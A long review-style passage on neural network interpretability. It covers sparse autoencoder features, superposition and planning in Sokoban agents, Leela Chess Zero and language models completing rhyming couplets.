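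Having thousands of candidate features also creates a statistical problem, because some will correlate with any given property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests which features are related to whether a film review is positive. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and gave each one a decoy that had the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the reviews. A feature passed if it was more useful than its decoy for predicting sentiment, by a margin chosen to keep false discoveries to about 10%. Only 129 passed. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, since a feature for legal terminology should fail a test about film reviews. The result is a reason to be wary of correlations in a large dictionary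 of features, but it doesn't show how many of the features are real.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features capture what a model represents, they should help with practical tasks. A linear probe is the natural comparison because it learns one direction from labeled examples of a property. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares the two in difficult conditions, such as when labeled data are scarce or partly wrong. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) cites the finding that SAE features offer little advantage across that paper's 113 datasets. It similarly reports that a new type of autoencoder clearly beat older ones on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on these datasets.

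Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a mixed record for controlling models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, including one on making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. In that study, adding the difference between two average activations to the model's hidden state scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

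Defenders of the method reply that such comparisons often use it badly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got results close to those of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on AxBench, a benchmark where sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had done poorly at steering a model's output. It used labeled data to select and describe the features, which gives up some of the appeal of a method that originally needed no labels. Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE features allow more precise removal of a concept, but only with a suitable edit. SAE features beat the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons when they weakened activations in proportion to how typical they were of the concept, but in only 19 when they silenced the units entirely.

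In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be worse for acting on known concepts, but defend them as tools for discovering unknown ones. This is reasonable because a probe can only find what someone has thought to label, though success is harder to verify when the concepts are unknown.

Success on a task would not settle whether superposition is the right explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changed a model's answer through a normally dormant pathway, without revealing how the model usually produces the answer. Conversely, an autoencoder could fail on a network with extensive superposition because it learned the wrong directions.

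### Mixed units without a shortage of neurons

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to rotation, a misalignment between feature directions and neurons that can produce mixed-meaning units even without superposition. Inside a layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so features have some tendency to align with neurons during training, but no such function acts on the hidden state passed between layers. The measurements on Gemma-2-2B and CLIP used hidden-state coordinates, so they would probably have shown mixed-meaning units even if those models stored few features.

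Neurons inside layers may therefore be more usable than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends getting as much as possible out of them before turning to learned dictionaries, and notes that recent work on circuits has not used them as a baseline. It also acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

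Some neurons appear to mix meanings because words themselves can have several meanings. A neuron that fires for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may just detect the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, neuron activity was more similar between sentences that used the same word in different senses than between sentences that used different words in the same sense. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

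Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not remove this effect. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active for these words failed to distinguish their senses, and a dictionary four times larger did no better. One GPT-2 feature fired on 47.5% of all inputs and responded similarly to different senses of 232 words, although its automatically generated label described only adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale.

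But word forms explain only part of the mixing. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms, only 6.5–10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that had counted as polysemantic changed category. They consider this a lower bound because their correction covers only the clearest word detectors. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* suggests a related cause: language models split rare words into pieces, and the same piece can occur in words with unrelated meanings.

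The best evidence for superposition in large models comes from their output layer, where the number of tokens and dimensions is nearly enough to establish it. GPT-2 small has one direction for each of about 50,000 tokens in a space of 768 dimensions, so these directions cannot all be at right angles. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a toy model with strong superposition, in which the error caused by overlap falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the layer. The losses of open language models fit this pattern. However, the study treats each token as one feature and does not measure the layers before the output, where most of the interesting features should be.

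Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition. In the closest experiment they describe, researchers split neurons into sparser ones without adding nonzero weights. On small logic tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, as one would expect if features had been competing for neurons. Random splits worked almost as well as non-random ones.

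### Robot policies and the diversity hypothesis

According to the diversity hypothesis, interpretable features develop where the training data are varied enough. Testing this in a foundation model would mean training the same network several times on equally large but increasingly varied datasets and rating how interpretable its features are each time, as the CoinRun study did with game levels. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

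It would also be easy to misread, because Gerasimov and colleagues mention earlier work in which autoencoders produced features with plausible explanations even for transformers with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so those features must reflect the variety of the text passing through it. A test of the hypothesis would need to separate this effect from what training adds.

Robot policies provide some indirect evidence, because developers often fine-tune them on only a few tasks. In 2026, Swann and colleagues applied autoencoders to two such policies and concluded that most features were memorized, meaning they fired only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most 10% of the features were general, and in OpenVLA fewer than 0.5% were. This is what the diversity hypothesis would predict for narrow training data.

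Ahmed and colleagues argue that the method produced this result. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a camera frame into one vector before training the autoencoder. When Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate, they found many features whose names still held from new starting positions and on a task absent from the autoencoder's training data. Two autoencoders with different random starts shared 81–83% of their named features. An autoencoder for an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no features that qualified for a name. The features therefore did depend on training under this stricter test, unlike in the work on random transformers. But if the share of general features depends this much on the method, it can't yet be used as evidence about the variety of the training data.

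The main purpose of their work was to detect and explain failures. For each named feature, a monitor records whether it is on, how often it has been on over three recent periods, and how often it switches. These numbers form a vector f, and the monitor gives each step the score s = w·f + w₀, where the weights w come from earlier successes and failures. It raises an alarm when the score stays high for several frames. Because the score is a weighted sum, its difference from the average successful score s̄ splits exactly into one term per number:

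s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ (fⱼ − f̄ⱼ)

where f̄ is the average of f in successful runs. The largest terms identify the concepts responsible. If the feature for closing the gripper is on while the feature for being near the bowl is off, for example, the monitor can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

In simulation with π0.5, the monitor detected 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used the full activations detected 95%, with 6% false alarms. The two were about equally good with OpenVLA. On a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the best version of the monitor detected 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. The standard version did slightly worse than the monitor that used the full activations.

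The monitor's explanations were less successful than its alarms. Its written diagnosis named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, and a simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts.

They also tested whether the policies act through the named features. In OpenVLA, forcing a single feature on moved the arm in the direction its name describes for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The arm moved that way in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, the same kind of edit moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. A feature's name can therefore be 90% accurate on new data and still be a poor guide to what editing that feature will do.

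### Verdicts

As in small game-playing agents, units with mixed responses are common in language, vision-language and robot-control models. Training on more varied data has not made single units generally easy to interpret. It is still unknown how common mixed units are among the neurons inside layers, where a clear measurement would be more informative than one of hidden-state coordinates.

Superposition is a plausible but unproven explanation. To demonstrate it in the middle of a large model, researchers would need to identify more features than the layer has dimensions, and show that the features' directions overlap and that each feature can still be read out. They cannot do this convincingly while impaired autoencoders pass nearly the same tests as trained ones. Rotation and shared word forms also account for some of the mixing, so superposition would not be the only cause even if researchers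 demonstrated it.

The diversity hypothesis is untested in foundation models. Autoencoders find many interpretable features in models trained on varied data, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but testing whether the variety is responsible would require comparable models trained on less varied data.

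## How game-playing networks plan internally

The features found in CoinRun agents describe what is on the screen now, but a network that plans also has to represent what it will do later. Researchers looking for such representations in game agents started with the Sokoban network that Guez and colleagues built in 2019. The network is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting the board after a move. Its core is a stack of three recurrent layers, which carry a memory from one move to the next. The network runs through the stack three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for every square.

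After a billion steps of training, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of the test levels, while the best of several networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 84%. They then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave it more time to compute before moving. It solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels this way. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not benefit.

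### Why behavior could not settle the question

Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist". They looked for three signs of planning: success in unfamiliar situations, learning from little data, and better play when given more time. They defended this choice by arguing that if a network imitated a planning algorithm almost perfectly, it would be strange to deny that it plans just because of how it works inside.

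Other mechanisms could produce the same signs. For example, each layer passes information mainly between neighboring squares, so extra ticks might help only because they give information about one corner of the board time to reach another. A network that used only good rules of thumb could then also play better after a pause. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

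The researchers guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about single squares. They looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either value can also be "never". The board does not show these facts, and the researchers could label them correctly only after an episode had ended.

They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square. Each probe has only 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible answers, so it can hardly compute a route by itself. It still did far better than a probe given the board instead of the network's memory. Giving the probe a 3 by 3 patch of squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

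Across a whole board, the probes' outputs form paths, usually from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and often several grew at once. In one level, a path first followed an obvious route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one. In another, the plan changed which box would go to which target. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. This is the weakest part of their case, because it rests on selected examples, and a path can change for reasons other than the network predicting that it would fail.

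There is better evidence that plans improve over time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks each time. Over those ticks, the plan the probes read from the network matched the agent's later behavior more and more closely.

### Forcing the agent to take the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a direction w for each answer, such as "down" or "never". Adding this direction to the activations g stored for a square,

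g′ = g + w

pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers built levels with a short route and a slightly longer one, between which the agent would normally choose the short one. They wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, in each case 25 designs with their rotations and reflections. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with directions from untrained, random probes.

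| Layer edited | Agent path | Agent path, random probe | Box path | Box path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some must have diverted the agent quite often. The gap is still large in the third layer, and the probes showed that the agent's represented plan changed along with its route.

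Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps during early training. It began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This correlation fits the idea that extra time helps by improving the plan.

### Harder levels

Changing an agent's plan is easier in levels with two good routes, since a small intervention can make it prefer the other one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used difficult levels from the standard Sokoban set and tried to change individual planned steps. Their box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the direction of a planned push had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. For the agent's own steps, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

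These results are less contradictory than they seem. Many of the edits would have sent a box somewhere useless, and when the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, as a competent planner should. But the researchers also suspect that their edits left contradictory information on other squares. If so, some of the failures reflect the editing method more than the agent.

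In the same study, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. It apparently learned to do this to give itself more time to compute. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and the represented plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. Those agents replaced some of their circling with standing still, but the total time they spent on the two stayed about the same.

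Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On the levels that the agent could solve only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without those steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious about search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was. The waiting time a level required also didn't match how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network plans without explicit search.

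### How the network builds a path

A probe can find a plan without showing how the network produced it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced part of that process through the weights of the 2024 network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that individual channels already represent the plan, so they no longer needed probes. If a "push right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, they identified 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine directions. They could not interpret 21 of the others.

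To test these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier ticks, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with the probe. For the agent's own movements, direct editing raised the rate from the probe's 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers think the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

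The network extends its paths with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how the activation at one square affects its neighbors. In an idealized corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. Connections from the input first activate the "push right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target. A forward kernel then copies activity one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. After one round, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active, and after two rounds the path is complete. The forward kernel alone would have needed five rounds. Other kernels let paths turn corners, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to extend a path straight when it can.

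Now suppose there is a wall on square 4. Pushing right from square 3 is impossible, so the network puts a negative value on square 3. The same backward kernel weights that build a path then carry that value to square 2 and on to square 1, which erases the path from its far end and lets an alternative emerge.

When two routes compete, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had found no plans represented side by side and gave this as one reason to doubt that the network searches. These results weaken that reason.

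Whether this counts as search depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. A longer route earns less reward, but the activity of a path does not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The choice thus depends more on which route connects first than on a comparison of expected rewards. Even so, they present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. That label seems fair if reaching a target counts as the goal, though it suggests a more explicit calculation of value than they found.

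Two further results support this account of the mechanism. Four networks trained from other random seeds had the same kinds of kernels. With its path-extending kernels strengthened by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10 by 10 boards also solved a 40 by 40 level.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. The teams had no access to the web or to the earlier probing results of Bush and colleagues. On average, they recovered 75.8% of the 11 original findings. They did best at probing for future moves and worse at causal interventions, and they did not discover that the network plans both forward and backward. This suggests that the basic probing results are not hard to reproduce. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Chung co-wrote both papers and the AI models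 may have encountered the earlier one in training.

### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network without the engine's external search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model.

The study used about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that the chess network Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6.

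The researchers tested this with activation patching. They altered a position slightly, ran Leela on both versions, and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered version into the run on the original. If the correct move became less likely, the original activations had contained information needed to choose it. They picked alterations that changed Leela's top move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that the difference would depend on something subtler than a rule of thumb.

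In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, so a reduction of this size would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

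Information about the third move travels partly through one attention head in Leela's layer 12. An attention head moves information between positions, here the squares of the board, and has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for any given board. In this head, the weight linking the third move's landing square to the first move's was often the largest. Setting that weight alone to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect. The link mattered less in most puzzles, so Leela must also use the third move in other ways.

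Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed. Such interventions reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles they tested. Leela thus seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do after it has moved.

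Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each square y the score

s(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(a) + c

where h(y) is the activation vector for square y, a is the landing square of the first move, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The 92% applies only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, where the best continuation is also the one it would probably play.

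### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares different continuations, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the square where one line's third move would land often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. The effects were smaller than in Jenner and colleagues' experiments, but they are what one would expect if the prospects of both lines influence the choice.

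Cruz also analyzed later moves. Probes on Leela predicted the landing square of the seventh move with low accuracy, though still better than probes on an untrained network. The fifth move had a clear causal effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. Seven moves is therefore an upper limit for favorable positions rather than Leela's usual range.

The attention head in layer 12 was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when checkmate followed. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. This dependence on the type of position looks like a collection of specialized tricks. But the head responded to the same pattern of captures whether in the first three moves or two moves later, which suggests something more general than a memorized opening combination. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish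 true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching showed no significant direct effect when a reply landed on a different square from the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the replies in their puzzles are obvious. They also suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

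### Correct moves that Leela discards

A network may look ahead correctly and still not play the move it found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens, a tool from language-model research, to see which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped at an earlier layer. Playing strength generally rose with depth. But in some puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, yet its final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call forgotten, and 23,601 that met the same criteria except that Leela solved them.

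The look-ahead experiments showed much the same pattern when repeated on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, as was the link in layer 12. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Leela had therefore represented the winning continuation. In 63.4% of cases, the correct move remained its first choice until the last feed-forward layer, the part of the network that processes each square separately after the final round of attention.

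The discarded moves have something in common. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues used the scoring rules of an older chess program for concepts such as king safety. For each layer they calculated

Δc = Σₘ π(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability that layer gives to move m, c(s) is the concept's score in the current position, and c(sₘ) is its score after the move. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while later layers put more weight on the safety of Leela's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

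The researchers then shifted the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't prove that the intervention only uncovered solutions Leela had already found. The intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which no layer had preferred the right move. Since most of these puzzles reward aggression, making Leela more aggressive should help somewhat, whatever caused the error.

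A flaw in Leela's training objective is a less likely explanation. Leela learns to predict which moves an external search will visit most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. They attribute the forgetting to caution that usually helps in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it doesn't.

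A single case from a newer Leela network is consistent with this. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's layers with sparse approximations, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, to trace how individual features influence each move. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defense. They also found that the network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel, through separate pathways.

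### Why these plans were possible to find

Researchers had unusually good hints about where to look for plans in both games. The Sokoban network and Leela each keep separate activations for every square, and researchers found the plans at the squares they concerned. Bush and colleagues chose their two probe targets with this layout in mind. They also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrent layers and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

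Jenner and colleagues also made look-ahead easier to find by selecting puzzles where it was likely, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in an ordinary game. They add that chess may favor look-ahead more than most tasks do, and that no conclusions about language models follow immediately from their findings. A language model has no board on which researchers can look for a future move, although in rhyming verse they at least know where a planned word has to appear.

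## Whether language models plan internally

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the last word of the first line and fit the words before it. A language model could look for a rhyme only near the end of the second line, or choose one early and write towards it. The couplet may be the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which happened.

### The rabbit at the line break

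Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, can choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates part of a network's computation using features that are mostly inactive. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

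When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the planned word had influenced them. In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and tried adding a feature for "green" at different positions, but this affected the final word only when they added it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. This resembles the Sokoban experiment, in which Bush and colleagues wrote new steps into the network's memory and the agent usually followed them.

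Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. As Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the full experiment. Several groups have therefore looked for the same thing in open models, and their results seem to contradict one another.

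### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. A model that has read n tokens plans forward if its representation of a word causes it to produce that word at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

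For example, a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward. It was probably not planning backward, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was.

Most earlier studies tested only whether a probe could predict later words from a model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen consider this too weak a test of planning. A probe could easily predict the next numbers from a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, but such a model has nothing to plan. Consistent with this objection, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that its probes became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict, and that they could predict far ahead only in tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern.

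Hanna and Ameisen also tested how much models use the information a probe can read. They gave several models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for a second that introduces a new animal. A probe could often predict from the activations at the end of the prompt which of the four most common animals would appear. Its F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3-8B. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually still wrote the original one. The words before the animal were also not very specific to it. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

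### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test of planning is whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". One prompt ends with "Someone who handles financial records is", and the natural continuation is "an accountant". To prefer "an" to "a", the model needs some information about the word that comes after the article. The researchers collected 458 such descriptions and tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "A" is correct for 353 of the descriptions, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models did well on "a". The two smallest never chose "an", the next two sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

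In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate other features that promote "an", which the model then writes. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the correct article less likely. When a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the planned word's features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the two middle-sized models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

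The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" partly through intermediate features, not just by resembling the output direction for "an" and pushing towards it directly. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only a direct push could have any effect, edits to the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is harder to defend for a second task, where the prompt says that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and continues "Now there". The model has to choose "is" because one dog remains. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters always got this right, and the smaller ones mostly failed. The smaller models could do the subtraction, since they went on to write phrases like "there are 1 dog", but the result did not guide their choice of verb.

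The ability does not extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun that follows, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and editing the planned word had little effect. Even where planning succeeds, it covers only two tokens, the article and the noun.

### Rhymes without preparation

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had the same Qwen3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its features suggest that it usually starts the second line without much of a plan for how the line will end. Features that detect when the line is about to end then make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyming sound.

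The researchers then intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the second line a model had written under this intervention and the one it had written originally, then had the model complete each with the intervention still in place. If the model had written the new line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the new line than the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases.

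The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active just before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this while models continued ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". However, even for the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

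### Twenty-three models that seem to plan

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions with and without training to follow instructions. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they wrote 85 first lines for training and 20 for testing. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated

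s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

and added s to the activations of a single token at the end of the first line. With a vector for changing "-ick" to "-ain", for example, a model that has read a line ending in "brick" should end the next line with a word like "rain".

Editing the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually about as well as the model rhymed without editing. The edit also changed the words before the rhyme. After the line about a house of reddish brick, the unedited Gemma2 9B was most likely to write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the edit, it was most likely to end the line with "sun and rain".

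Maar and colleagues also tested whether such lines lead up to their rhymes. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model can still produce "trick" without the first line if the second line prepares for it. All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance, including for lines written under the edit. The researchers concluded that planning is universal and starts in models with as few as one billion parameters.

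That conclusion depends on what the edit changes. The second line must rhyme with the last word of the first, and edits at that word typically worked best in a model's lower layers, close to the input. They may therefore do much the same as changing "brick" to "rain" in the prompt. A model that only looks back at the rhyme word when needed would respond to these edits in the same way. An edit at the line break better tests whether the model has already turned the rhyme word into a plan. Edits there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

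### Where the rhyme information is used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme, and this signal was clearest in the largest model of each family. They then used activation patching, as in the chess experiments, on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. After a successful patch, the model followed the line ending in "fright" with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

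The table gives the share of second lines that took the other rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the rhyme word largely stops having an effect and patching the line break starts to have one. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. The exact percentages in the table are uncertain because each comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of lines, though the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for that to explain.

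In the other models, a probe could often decode the rhyme at the line break, but patching showed that the model hardly used it there. Probes alone would have suggested far more planning.

### Looking for the plan in small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public transcoders. Adding a feature for a new word had a detectable effect in 247 of 444 combinations of prompt and feature. In all 247, adding the feature had the most effect at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, where the edit can simply push the model to write the word next.

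Those prompts stopped one word short of the rhyme, so there was little left to plan. Jacopin therefore also stopped some prompts at the line break and let the models write the whole last line, for a total of 8,640 lines. When Jacopin added a feature for "around" to Gemma 2 2B at the line break, 703 of 720 lines started with that word, but the effect did not reach the end of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the rhyme the poem called for.

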